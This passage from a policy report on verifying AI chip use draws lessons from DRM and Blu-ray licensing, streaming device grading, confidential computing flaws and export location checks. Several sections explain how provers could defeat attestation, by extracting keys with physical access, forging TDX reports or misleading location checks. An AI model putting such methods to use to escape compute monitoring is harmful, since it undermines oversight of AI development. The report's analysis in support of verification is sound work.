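Many early high-definition televisions had only analogue inputs, which cannot carry HDCP. If AACS had banned analogue outputs from the start, their owners could not have watched Blu-ray films in high definition. The licence instead gave makers two deadlines, several years after the first Blu-ray players went on sale in 2006.

| Period | Analogue video from newly sold players |
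|---|---|
| To the end of 2010 | High definition allowed |
| 2011 | Standard definition only on new models; makers could still sell existing models with high definition |
| 2012 and 2013 | Standard definition only |
| From 2014 | None |

These rules did not change the players people already owned. Sony's *What is Analog Sunset?* explains that from January 2011 studios could also restrict older players by adding an instruction, the Image Constraint Token, to new discs. Engadget's *Analog sunset begins, all the new Blu-ray players will only output HD* (2011) reported that the token reduced the analogue picture to 540 lines, a quarter of the pixels of full high definition at the usual proportions. Studios had to disclose the token on the box and could not add it to discs already sold. TWICE (2011), an electronics trade publication, noted that each studio would decide whether to use it.

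The digital rights group EFF, which had published Schoen's criticism of Palladium, argued that the phase-out would not affect piracy. People had already broken AACS, and the studios themselves admitted that a camera pointed at a television could make a good copy. EFF's argument was strong, because closing the analogue route would matter only to people who could not copy the disc itself, and in 2007 hobbyists had shown how to copy it.

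The phase-out was more successful at moving the industry to new hardware. Makers had years to redesign their products, and customers could keep using the players they owned. A similar rule for AI chips would ban sales of chips without attestation after a fixed date. Older chips would keep their full performance, and the verifier would have no equivalent of the Image Constraint Token to reduce it.

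### Ultra HD Blu-ray on PCs

A PC owner can run other software alongside a disc-playing program and try to read the film from memory. The licence for Ultra HD Blu-ray therefore required hardware to protect the film during playback. A moderator on the support forum of CyberLink, which makes the playback program PowerDVD, wrote in October 2021 that the only such method available was Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment in some Intel processors. PCs with AMD processors lacked SGX, so they could not play the discs with licensed software.

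Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, starting with the 11th generation. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reports that the datasheets for 11th- and 12th-generation desktop chips mark it as deprecated. Intel confirmed on its support site that systems with these processors cannot play Ultra HD discs, although ordinary Blu-ray discs, which do not require SGX, still work.

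A new PC could therefore be unable to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs that an older one could. CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advised customers who wanted to keep playing them to stay on the 7th to 10th generations of Intel's Core processors. It also told them to check before updating Windows or Intel's drivers, because an update might remove SGX support even on a processor that had it. Owners thus had a reason to put off updates that might also fix security flaws.

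Customers who followed this advice kept official support for only about two more years. In November 2023 CyberLink ended Ultra HD Blu-ray playback in PowerDVD 20, 21 and 22 and in its subscription version. Stand-alone players, which never depended on SGX, could still play the discs.

This loss happened because Intel stopped including SGX, not because anyone broke it. Another industry's licence had made SGX essential, and Intel dropped it despite being one of AACS's founders. The playback program's maker could not supply a substitute, and the disc licence could not oblige Intel to keep making SGX. A regime for AI chips that accepted only one company's attestation hardware would run the same risk whenever that company redesigned its products.

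## Streaming video and graded access for older devices

After a Blu-ray disc is sold, the studio cannot change which players can play it. A streaming service keeps its films on its own servers and decides at each playback whether to release the decryption keys, and for what picture quality. It can therefore send the sharpest version to a well-protected television and still let an old phone play a lower-quality one.

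### How Widevine and PlayReady grade devices

The industry calls its copy protection digital rights management, or DRM. Google bought one such system, Widevine, in 2010. According to *Your DRM Can Watch You Too* (2023), Widevine is the most widely deployed DRM system and runs on Android phones, televisions and most web browsers.

Widevine sorts devices into levels by where they unlock the film's key, decrypt the film, and turn the result into pictures. Fora Soft, a company that builds video software, describes the levels as follows.

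- **L1:** all three operations take place in a trusted execution environment, so the phone's ordinary software sees neither the key nor the pictures.
- **L2:** the key and the decryption stay in the protected area, but the device produces the pictures outside it. Almost no device on sale uses this level.
- **L3:** everything runs as ordinary software, with no help from the hardware.

Google certifies each device model and its firmware for L1, and the factory gives each unit keys tied to that level. An owner cannot raise the level by installing an app, but can accidentally lower it. L1 depends on secure boot, so a phone usually drops to L3 when its owner unlocks it to install a different operating system. ASUS warns its customers about this.

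Microsoft's PlayReady assigns devices numbered security levels. According to Axinom, which sells licensing services to video companies, level 150 is for testing, 2000 means software protection and 3000 means hardware protection. Microsoft introduced level 3000 in 2015 (ExpressPlay, *Microsoft® PlayReady DRM*). Because it added the new level above 2000, devices at 2000 kept their grade and services could reserve their highest-quality video for the new hardware.

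Microsoft also leaves more to manufacturers, letting the maker of a finished product assess it against the level 3000 requirements without having to show anyone its tests. That may be enough between companies bound by a licence, but a government checking a rival would want to see the tests.

Neither system covers every device. Google lists Apple's Safari browser and Microsoft's Xbox among the platforms without Widevine. Streaming services reach customers on those platforms by supporting several DRM systems, which is practical because one encrypted file can work with all of them.

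### One playback request

Suppose a service encrypts the standard-definition, high-definition and 4K versions of a film with three different keys. It gives the standard-definition key to any device that Google has not revoked, and the other two only to L1 devices. A subscriber who pays for 4K but opens the film on an unrevoked L3 phone receives only the standard-definition key.

1. The phone downloads a description of the film, which lists the versions and the identifiers of their keys.
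2. Widevine's software on the phone prepares a licence request with those identifiers, the device's certificate and its security level. It signs the request with the device's private key.
3. The phone sends the request to the service, never directly to Google. The service checks it and adds its own business rules, which might reflect the subscriber's plan.
4. The licence server checks the certificate and confirms that Google has not revoked the device.
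5. The server compares the phone's level with the minimum for each key. It puts the standard-definition key in the licence and leaves out the other two.
6. The server encrypts the licence so that only this phone can use it.
7. The phone unlocks the key and plays the film in standard definition.

The signed request is a form of attestation, because the server can use it to identify what kind of device sent it. The subscriber could download the 4K file to the same phone but could not decrypt it. If the service had used one key for all three versions, the server could only have refused the phone or given it access to all three.

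The screen and cable can limit quality as well as the device. Both need a recent version of HDCP for 4K, and Netflix's *How to get the best video quality* explains that if either falls short, the film plays at the best quality that part supports.

A service can also make licences expire. Microsoft's *Media Services v3 with Widevine license template overview* describes settings for how long a licence lasts and how often the player must renew it. If every licence lasted four hours, a revoked device could keep playing for at most four hours after the server learned of the revocation.

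### Resolution limits in late 2026

Fora Soft published these limits in November 2026. Standard definition has about 480 lines, high definition 720 or 1,080, and 4K 2,160.

| Device | Protection | Highest quality |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Android TV or 4K streaming stick | Widevine L1 | 4K |
| Recent certified Android phone | Widevine L1 | High definition to 4K, depending on the service and screen |
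| Older, unlocked or uncertified Android phone | Widevine L3 | Standard definition on most paid services |
| Chrome or Edge on a qualifying Windows PC | PlayReady 3000 | Netflix 4K; Disney+ 720 lines |
| Chrome on a Mac | Widevine L3 | Netflix 1,080 lines; Disney+ 720 lines |
| Chromebook with hardware protection | Widevine L1 | Netflix 4K on some models; Disney+ 720 lines; Prime Video standard definition in the browser |

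According to Netflix's help pages, Android phones need L1 for high definition, and L3 phones are limited to standard definition. The limits also change as hardware protection spreads. Windows users had to use Microsoft's Edge browser to watch Netflix in 4K, but Android Authority (2026) reported in August that 4K also appeared to work in Chrome.

Services can treat devices with the same Widevine level differently. Netflix sends standard definition to an L3 phone but up to 1080p to Chrome on a Mac, which is also L3. Google sets the levels, and each service sets its own limits within its contracts with the studios. The limits probably differ because people can buy phones with L1, whereas Widevine offers only L3 in desktop browsers on Windows, Macs and Linux. Limiting L3 to standard definition affects older and cheaper phones, but in browsers it would affect everyone who uses Chrome on a Mac.

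Services treat old software in a similar way. According to Netflix, computers running Windows 7 or 8 may still work, but only in standard definition. Phones with Android 5 to 8 can run older versions of its app, while the latest version needs Android 9. Support eventually ends, and Netflix warns that its app may no longer be available on some televisions and streaming devices made before 2015.

### Phones that no longer receive security updates

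Google can revoke a device model that no longer receives security updates, but a streaming service can ignore the revocation and send it decryption keys anyway. *WideLeak* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) tested how often services do so by trying to play a film in each of ten streaming apps on a Nexus 5, a 2013 phone whose last official system was Android 6.

Disney+, HBO Max and Starz refused to license the phone. Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Hulu, myCanal, Showtime, OCS and Salto played the film, all below high definition. Amazon's app used its own built-in copy of Widevine instead of the phone's.

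Patat and colleagues concluded that many services care more about reaching customers than about applying Google's revocation rules. They looked at only one phone model and ten services, too few to reliably estimate the share across the industry, and the services may have changed their policies since.

They argued that services should follow the revocations strictly, because nobody will repair a weakness in a phone that no longer gets updates. The resolution cap partly addresses this. If protection on the old phone fails, whoever exploits it gets the film only in standard definition, because the server never sent the phone the keys for higher resolutions. A service that refuses the phone avoids even that loss but may lose a paying customer.

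### When a device loses its certification

Google can downgrade a model to a lower level or revoke it, in which case services that follow Google's rules send it no keys. Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, which relays Google's notices, records that in 2023 Google began to revoke and downgrade models on the fourth Tuesday of each month, while continuing to revoke individual devices daily. A decision about a model therefore takes effect within about five weeks, whereas AACS LA can take up to 180 days to disable a shared key, and then only for new discs.

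Each service still has to act on the decision. Axinom reminds customers who run their own licence servers to keep updating their list of device certificates. Since February 2026, Axinom has returned different error codes for temporary and permanent revocations.

A fault can also lower a device's level. XDA Developers' *Some Google Pixel users face issues with HD Netflix playback* reported that some of Google's own phones had fallen from L1 to L3 after updates, and that Netflix then limited them to 540 lines, a sixteenth of the pixels of 4K. Google shipped a fix in March 2022, according to Fora Soft. In the meantime, the phones still worked and played films, but with a poorer picture. A mistaken downgrade does much less harm than a faulty Secure Boot update, which can stop a PC from starting.

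Google is stricter with web browsers, which are easier to update. It released a new version of Widevine for desktop browsers with Chrome 142 on 28 October 2025 and planned to revoke all earlier versions on 20 January 2026. Most browsers update themselves, so most viewers would notice nothing. Computers with Windows 7 or 8 cannot run the versions released since August 2024. A service that wanted to keep viewers on those computers had to override the revocation and accept the risk of films being copied through software with a known weakness.

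Stored licences weaken revocation, because a device that already holds one can play a film without contacting the server. Google removed them from desktop browsers with Chrome 140 in September 2025, which ended offline viewing there.

A system that checks every playback also stops working if its servers do. Axinom's *Widevine Cloud License Service Sunset* (2026) reports that Google will close its cloud licensing service on 13 April 2027. Fora Soft warns that if services relying on it have not moved to another licence server by then, Widevine playback will fail on all their customers' devices, L1 as well as L3.

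### Grading access to AI computing

Graded access works for video because the service has the film and the device must get a key from it for each playback. Some organisations have similar control over AI computing.

Because a cloud provider owns its chips and must approve every job, it could allow jobs of any size on chips that produce signed records but only small jobs on older chips. Weather forecasters and university laboratories could then keep using the older chips. Reaching the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft limit of 10^24 operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours at the H100's rated speed. If the provider allowed each customer 50,000 chip-hours a month on older chips, a single customer would need more than five months to reach the limit.

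However, a customer with six accounts could reach the same total in one month if it could combine the work. To detect this, providers would have to know who their customers were and compare records. Video services don't have to add up what a household watches on its different devices, because each licence covers one film on one device.

In another respect, graded access works better for computing than for video. If the protection on one L1 device fails, someone can make a 4K copy that anyone can share, however carefully the service has graded its other devices. With rented chips, the harm grows with the amount of computing, so a provider that wrongly trusts ten chips loses control of only those ten.

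A body that issued operating licences for AI chips could also grade access. If a chip maker were late in repairing faulty firmware, the body could slow the maker's customers' chips to a tenth of their speed until the repair arrived, instead of stopping them. At that speed, 1,000 H100s would take about 116 days to reach the draft limit, longer than a 90-day repair period. An owner of 10,000 would need only 12 days, so the permitted speed would have to depend on how many chips each owner had.

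A chip seller could offer its newest products only to buyers whose existing chips attest. This would give owners a reason to upgrade, much as sharper video makes L1 a selling point for phones. The seller loses most of this influence after a sale, except through repairs and updates.

None of these organisations could stop an owner from training on chips already in its own data centre, unless the chips had a licence lock. Without one, the owner would notice a low grade only when it tried to buy more chips, rent capacity or get support from the manufacturer.

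## Confidential computing and the cost of a broken root of trust

Confidential computing lets cloud customers check a rented machine before they send it their data, much as a streaming service checks a device before it releases a film's key. NVIDIA extended the technology to AI chips with the H100, so it is the closest existing equivalent of the attestation that a verifier of AI rules would need. Its makers have had to deal with a long list of flaws, and their record gives some idea of what the consequences of a broken root of trust would be.

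### What each feature protects

A cloud company usually divides each server into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The program that divides the server, called a hypervisor, can normally read everything in the virtual machines' memory, and so can the staff who control it. Confidential computing encrypts the customer's part of the memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so the hypervisor can read only encrypted data. The processor also measures the initial contents of the protected memory and signs a report for the customer.

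| Feature | First sold | What it shields | What its signed report identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 2015 | One part of a program | The code and starting data of that part |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 2021 | A whole virtual machine | The machine's memory at launch, the processor and its security firmware versions |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | A whole virtual machine | The machine's memory at launch, Intel's security software versions, and measurements added later |
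| NVIDIA confidential computing | 2023 | A GPU's memory and its traffic with the main processor | The GPU, its firmware and its security settings |

SGX shields the least code, which leaves less room for mistakes, but developers have to write software specially for it. Gloria Z notes that early versions also had little memory. SEV-SNP and TDX can run existing software. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX after the Diamond Rapids generation of server processors. Anyone whose checks depend on SGX reports will then have to rebuild those checks.

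NVIDIA's feature works together with one of the others, because a GPU takes its instructions from the server's main processor, the CPU. A confidential AI job runs roughly as follows.

1. The CPU creates a protected virtual machine and measures its starting memory.
2. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for a signed report and checks it.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the traffic between them.
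4. The CPU signs its own report, and the software attaches the result of the GPU check.
5. The customer checks the evidence and sends the keys that unlock its model and data.

The CPU's report, not the GPU's, identifies the model and the training program. If the CPU's report is forged, a verifier can still confirm that the GPU is genuine, but not what software it is running. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt the security of the other fast chips in a cluster, especially CPUs, as well as that of the AI chips.

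An H100 can also train models with confidential computing switched off, so the feature constrains only owners who choose to use it.

### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's confidential computing feature now supports work across several GPUs, though older papers often state that it does not. At first, a protected virtual machine could use only one H100. NVIDIA later let one virtual machine use all eight GPUs in a server, but left the traffic on the fast links between them unencrypted. Next-generation Blackwell GPUs encrypt those links as well.

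In January 2026 NVIDIA announced Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which was due to go on sale in the second half of the year. NVIDIA described the largest version, a rack of 72 GPUs, as its first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the CPUs and the links between GPUs.

The connection between CPU and GPU has also improved. With the H100, data passes through an encrypted staging area in ordinary memory, which requires extra copying. Intel's *Enabling Business Opportunity Through Platform Security* (2025) describes a newer method, TDX Connect, in which the GPU reads the protected memory directly and the two chips form a single logical protected area. Intel's annual security report (2026) lists Blackwell among the supported platforms and quotes a Microsoft manager saying that the version for Microsoft's cloud is still in early development.

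A frontier training run would still need many racks. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, and that many would fill 228 of the new racks. Traffic between racks crosses the data centre's network, so the training software would have to encrypt it, and the racks would have to check one another's reports before exchanging data. A verifier would then have to confirm that all 228 racks belonged to the run the prover declared.

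### Recovery by version number

When researchers find a flaw in the firmware behind these features, the chipmaker can usually restore trust without replacing any chips. On Intel's and AMD's processors, recovery has five steps.

1. The maker repairs the firmware and raises its security version number.
2. The owner installs the repaired version.
3. The processor derives a new signing key from its permanent secret and the new version number.
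4. The maker issues a certificate for the new key.
5. Verifiers raise the minimum version they accept and reject reports from processors still on the old one.

The new key matters because someone may have used the flaw to copy the old one. A chain of hashes is one way to link the keys. Suppose a processor's permanent secret is S and its firmware can have up to 10 versions. The key for version v is

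K(v) = S hashed 11 − v times.

The key for version 7 is then S hashed four times, and the key for version 8 is S hashed three times. A processor that has moved to version 8 can hash its key once more to get the version 7 key and open data saved before the update. Someone who stole the version 7 key would have to reverse the hash to get the version 8 key, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. Once verifiers require version 8, the stolen key no longer passes their checks.

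The Trusted Computing Group recommends using attestation to confirm that fixes have reached the machines in a data centre, especially where the flaw could make a device misreport its own state. The linked keys help because a processor with the old firmware cannot sign as if it had the new version.

Intel had to go through this process in 2018, when researchers found that other software on the same machine could read secrets from SGX's protected memory. The flaw, known as Foreshadow, came from the processor's design, but Intel could work around it by changing the microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Patched machines then obtained new keys. In March 2025, Google researchers disclosed that five generations of AMD processors could accept forged microcode. AMD issued fixes, and SEV-SNP customers could check for them in the version numbers of the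 attestation report.

Recovery takes time even when it works. Intel releases microcode and firmware updates quarterly, which gives computer makers a chance to test them, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Patched 374 Vulnerabilities in 2024* (2025). A repair that just misses one release can therefore wait about three months, unless Intel treats it as urgent, and owners then have to install it. Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a repair exists, which would be hard on the owners of large AI clusters. The Trusted Computing Group warns that the biggest machines need almost every component working, so a few hundred rejected chips could leave thousands idle.

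Some flaws survive any number of updates:

- **Start-up code in read-only memory.** Baker and colleagues point out that nobody can edit this code after manufacture. If the first program is faulty, every later check depends on a faulty program.
- **The permanent secret.** Someone who extracts S can calculate the key for every version, including versions the maker has not yet released.
- **The circuits themselves.** Microcode can work around some design faults, as it did in 2018, but it cannot add a protection that the circuits were never built to provide.

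A chipmaker that loses control of its root key can recover without replacing chips if it has a reliable record of the genuine ones. It can create a new root and certify those chips again.

### The record in numbers

Using Intel's figures, Baker and colleagues report that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Intel's published comparisons show where the total comes from.

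| Firmware vulnerabilities | AMD | Intel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, 2024 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Root of trust, 2024 | about 31 | 7 | about 38 |
| Confidential computing, 2023–2025 | 55 | 31 | 86 |
| Root of trust, 2023–2025 | 85 | 12 | 97 |

AMD's figure of 31 root-of-trust flaws is an estimate. Bryant's *2024 Intel Product Security Report Released* states that AMD reported 4.4 times as many as Intel, which had seven. The four figures for 2024 add up to 55, which is coincidentally also AMD's three-year total for confidential computing alone.

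The two companies together reported 183 flaws in three years. Outside researchers found 37, and the companies' own staff found the rest. All 183 were in firmware, which makers can usually repair, so the count is little evidence of how often a maker has had to abandon a chip.

The figures are a poor guide to which company is safer, because a company that searches harder for flaws will also report more. Intel also compiled the figures to promote its own products. It acknowledges that 2023 was the first full year in which AMD published the flaws its own staff had found, and that AMD's security processor does more jobs than Intel's equivalent.

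NVIDIA's security record matters most for AI chips, but it is the hardest to assess. Bryant reports 18 high-severity vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's GPUs in 2024, without saying how many affected confidential computing. Baker and colleagues found that NVIDIA had no programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and that its leading chips handled security on a general-purpose control processor instead of a dedicated module. Intel, by contrast, had Google's security researchers examine TDX for nine months before its release. If researchers report few flaws in NVIDIA's confidential computing, the reason may be that they have examined it less.

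Security hardware can also improve over time. Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone as an example. In the early 2010s, owners could often bypass its secure boot, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.

### Physical access and the vendors' threat models

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of current Intel and AMD processors and extract secret keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, describes one result, a forged TDX report that passed Intel's checks with the best possible grade. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues announced in *DDRop* another attack requiring physical access, which affected protected virtual machines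 from both companies and again allowed forged TDX reports.

Intel and AMD did not dispute the 2025 finding. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that it applies to processors up to the Xeon 6 generation and says that such physical attacks remain outside the product's scope. AMD planned no repair for the same reason, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reported no evidence that anyone had used the method outside the laboratory. The forum post adds that microcode cannot repair Intel's memory-encryption circuits.

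The exclusion also affects vulnerability counts, because Intel did not give the finding an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* could therefore state in 2026 that outside researchers had found no breaks in confidential computing on Intel's latest platforms.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what these features are supposed to guard against. His objection has some support in Intel's sales material, where the company promises to keep cloud providers, who have physical access to the servers, from reading customers' data.

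The vendors' position is still defensible for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly need protection from faulty software, other customers and dishonest administrators working remotely. The cloud company keeps its servers in locked cages under cameras and would lose business if its staff tampered with them, so its physical security protects the customer too.

The vendors' threat model assumes that the chip's owner will provide physical security, but a verifier of AI rules needs protection from the owner. A prover that intends to cheat wants to defeat that security. It owns the building, controls the locks and cameras, and can take a chip to a government laboratory for as long as it likes.

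How much a prover could gain from an extracted key depends on what the verifier records. Many commercial customers accept a report from any genuine processor, so a prover could in principle use a key from one machine to sign many false reports. A verifier of AI rules could instead list the public key of every declared chip and accept each key for only one chip. To hide a forbidden run on 3,860 declared chips, as in the example based on Shavit's scheme, a prover would then have to falsify the reports covering all of them. Ansari relies on this difficulty when he argues that tamper-evident hardware is enough. The recent findings weaken his argument somewhat, because the researchers needed only modest equipment. The verifier would therefore also need seals and cameras that the prover cannot control, and Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras for this purpose.

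The verifier also has to know which chip it is communicating with. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of the Technical University of Dresden had found that a customer could check one server's report and end up connected to another machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none was sufficient. The weakness affected systems in use, including the one Meta built for private AI features in WhatsApp. Companies can change this protocol in software, and an internet standards group is now using mathematical proofs to check its replacement.

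### The cost of replacing chips

Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The 4 million comes from an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023, so replacing them would take about a year of production at the 2023 rate. The replacements would also compete for factory capacity with chips for new data centres. Epoch AI's more recent count is 20.2 million chips, about five times as many.

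The net cost could be lower. Owners replace AI chips after some years anyway, so if a flaw appeared halfway through the chips' working lives, early replacement would waste roughly half their value, or $60 billion. Owners might not need to replace the chips at all if exploiting the flaw required physical access and inspectors could seal and watch the servers. Seals would not help against a flaw that software can exploit, or against keys that someone has already copied.

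An agreement would need to settle in advance who pays to restore checks. The owners would have broken no rule, and a chipmaker might be unable to afford the cost. A prover that would rather escape checks has no reason to pay to restore them.

Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, mechanisms built into AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair. They trace this partly to commercial incentives, since better security can make a chip slower or delay its release. This is a reason to consider separate monitoring devices, which a regime could replace without scrapping the AI chips.

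### Algorithms fixed in silicon

A root of trust can also fail because advances in computing break its cryptography. Chips such as the H100 sign their reports with elliptic-curve cryptography, which is secure only while calculating a private key from its public key remains infeasible, as it is on present computers. A large enough quantum computer could do that calculation. Its owner could then derive a chipmaker's private key from the chipmaker's public certificate and certify any number of nonexistent chips, without physical access to a real one.

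In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for post-quantum signatures, which resist known quantum attacks. A firmware update can give a chip a new post-quantum key for signing its reports, but the code that checks the maker's signature on the firmware at start-up is in read-only memory and cannot be changed after manufacture. If that code accepts only elliptic-curve signatures, someone who can forge them can load false firmware that can use any new keys the chip holds.

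The first change is also best made while the old algorithm is sound. A chip can then sign its new key with its old one, and the maker can certify the new key on that evidence. After the old algorithm fails, a forger could produce the same evidence for a chip that does not exist. Microsoft had a similar constraint with Secure Boot, because the old key had to authorise part of the change before that key expired.

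The new signatures are larger, but a data-centre network can easily carry them. The H100's chain of five certificates and its report contain six signatures, which take 576 bytes at 96 bytes each. With the strongest version of ML-DSA, the main new standard, each signature takes 4,627 bytes and the six take about 28 kilobytes.

Intel introduced post-quantum checks on microcode in its PC processors in 2023 and in its server processors in 2024, and has moved memory encryption to longer keys. It plans for all new platforms to use quantum-resistant algorithms throughout by 2030. A server sold in 2029 without the full set of these algorithms, and used for five years, would still be running in 2034.

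Choosing a new algorithm carries its own risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers, working with one of its AI models, found a way to weaken HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it. A chipmaker that had already put HAWK into read-only memory could not have removed it from those chips. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), saw the timing as fortunate. If AI systems find weak candidates during the changeover, engineers can have more confidence in the algorithms that remain.

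The same researchers found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption method. According to Anthropic, neither finding affects any system now in use. If someone found a weakness in the signature algorithm that AI chips rely on, raising the firmware's version number would not be enough, because the new key would depend on the same mathematics as the old one. Owners would have to install firmware that uses a different algorithm, and chip makers would have to certify the new keys while they could still trust the old ones.

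Chipmakers can protect future chips by putting a hash-based signature check in read-only memory. Its security depends only on the hash function, which cryptographers understand better than the newer mathematics behind ML-DSA or HAWK. Signatures under NIST's hash-based standard are about 8 to 50 kilobytes, which is acceptable for firmware that a chip loads once each time it starts. Chips already sold with only an elliptic-curve check in read-only memory will keep it until their owners retire them.

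## Location checks on exported AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, is the first serious attempt to require a verification feature on AI chips. It is meant to enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it addresses a chip's location but not what the chip computes.

### Smuggling after the first sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls and approves chip sales. A researcher at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

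Smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The company then relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Even a small fraction of these would matter, since the forbidden month-long run in the example based on Shavit's scheme needed about 3,860 H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips indisputable but its volume unknown. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in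 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal the route of one suspicious shipment, but it doesn't help with chips that left the country years ago.

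### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can attest to its identity can also give evidence of its location, because signals take time to travel. The verifier needs a "landmark", a server at a known location.

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and replies.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, then checks the signature and certificates as in any attestation.
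4. It calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the signal travels at speed c and the round trip takes time t, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ c·t/2.

The division by two accounts for the signal's round trip. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so using that speed gives a limit that holds for any equipment.

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets a reply from it after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 600 kilometres from the landmark. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

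If the reply had taken 20 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres, and a circle of that radius contains both Johor and Shenzhen. The chip might have moved, or the network might have been busy. A slow reply therefore does not show that a chip is far from the landmark, although a fast one does show that it is near. Landmarks also have to be close to the chips they check. If the landmark were in Tokyo, about 5,300 kilometres from Singapore, even the fastest possible reply from Johor could also have come from a chip in Shenzhen.

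Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A verifier that assumed the signal travelled only through fibre would get a tighter limit of 400 kilometres for the 4-millisecond reply, but that limit could be wrong if the prover used a faster radio link.

The measured round-trip time, t, includes the time the chip takes to sign and any detours in the network, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET estimates an accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, while the CAIS Action Fund expects about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Either would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two buildings in one city or two nearby sites on opposite sides of a border.

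Satellite positioning is more precise than measuring signal delay, but its signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours signal delay because it is harder to fake.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports critics' concern that smugglers could mislead the checks with proxies, private networks or artificial delays. These could defeat a system that looked up a chip's internet address. They don't help against a check that times signed replies, because a detour or delay makes the chip look further away and a smuggler needs it to look closer. The root of trust is the more serious weakness, because the check locates whatever holds the chip's private key and fails if someone has extracted that key.

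Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. BIS addressed this separately in November 2026. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply firms headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, the measure that US export rules use. That is roughly 750 H100s.

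### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a full version as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Within a year of becoming law, it would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every AI data-centre chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern.

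The amendment names three such mechanisms and lets the department approve others:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements from a company headquartered in the United States, or another that the department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- signal-delay checks through a trusted landmark server.

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements made by a company, not by a chip. They count only if the company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The department could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies.

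The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a lock that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or a location feature that needs physical changes to the chip. Opponents had said the bill would put back doors in American chips, so these limits made it easier to support. They also mean that the Act could not produce the licence locks that CNAS proposed, so a chip that failed a location check would keep its full speed.

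The bill has moved further from checking what chips compute. A marked-up House draft of July 2025 includes wording about a study of "workload verification methods", which could have led towards the attestation of training runs that Shavit proposed. The June 2026 amendment does not call for such a study. It allows the department to require stronger mechanisms later, but the assessment could take two years and the requirement another two.

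The amendment also exempts chips in the United States, so it would help Washington check other countries' chips but give those countries no way to check American ones. Beijing has objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### Progress through Congress

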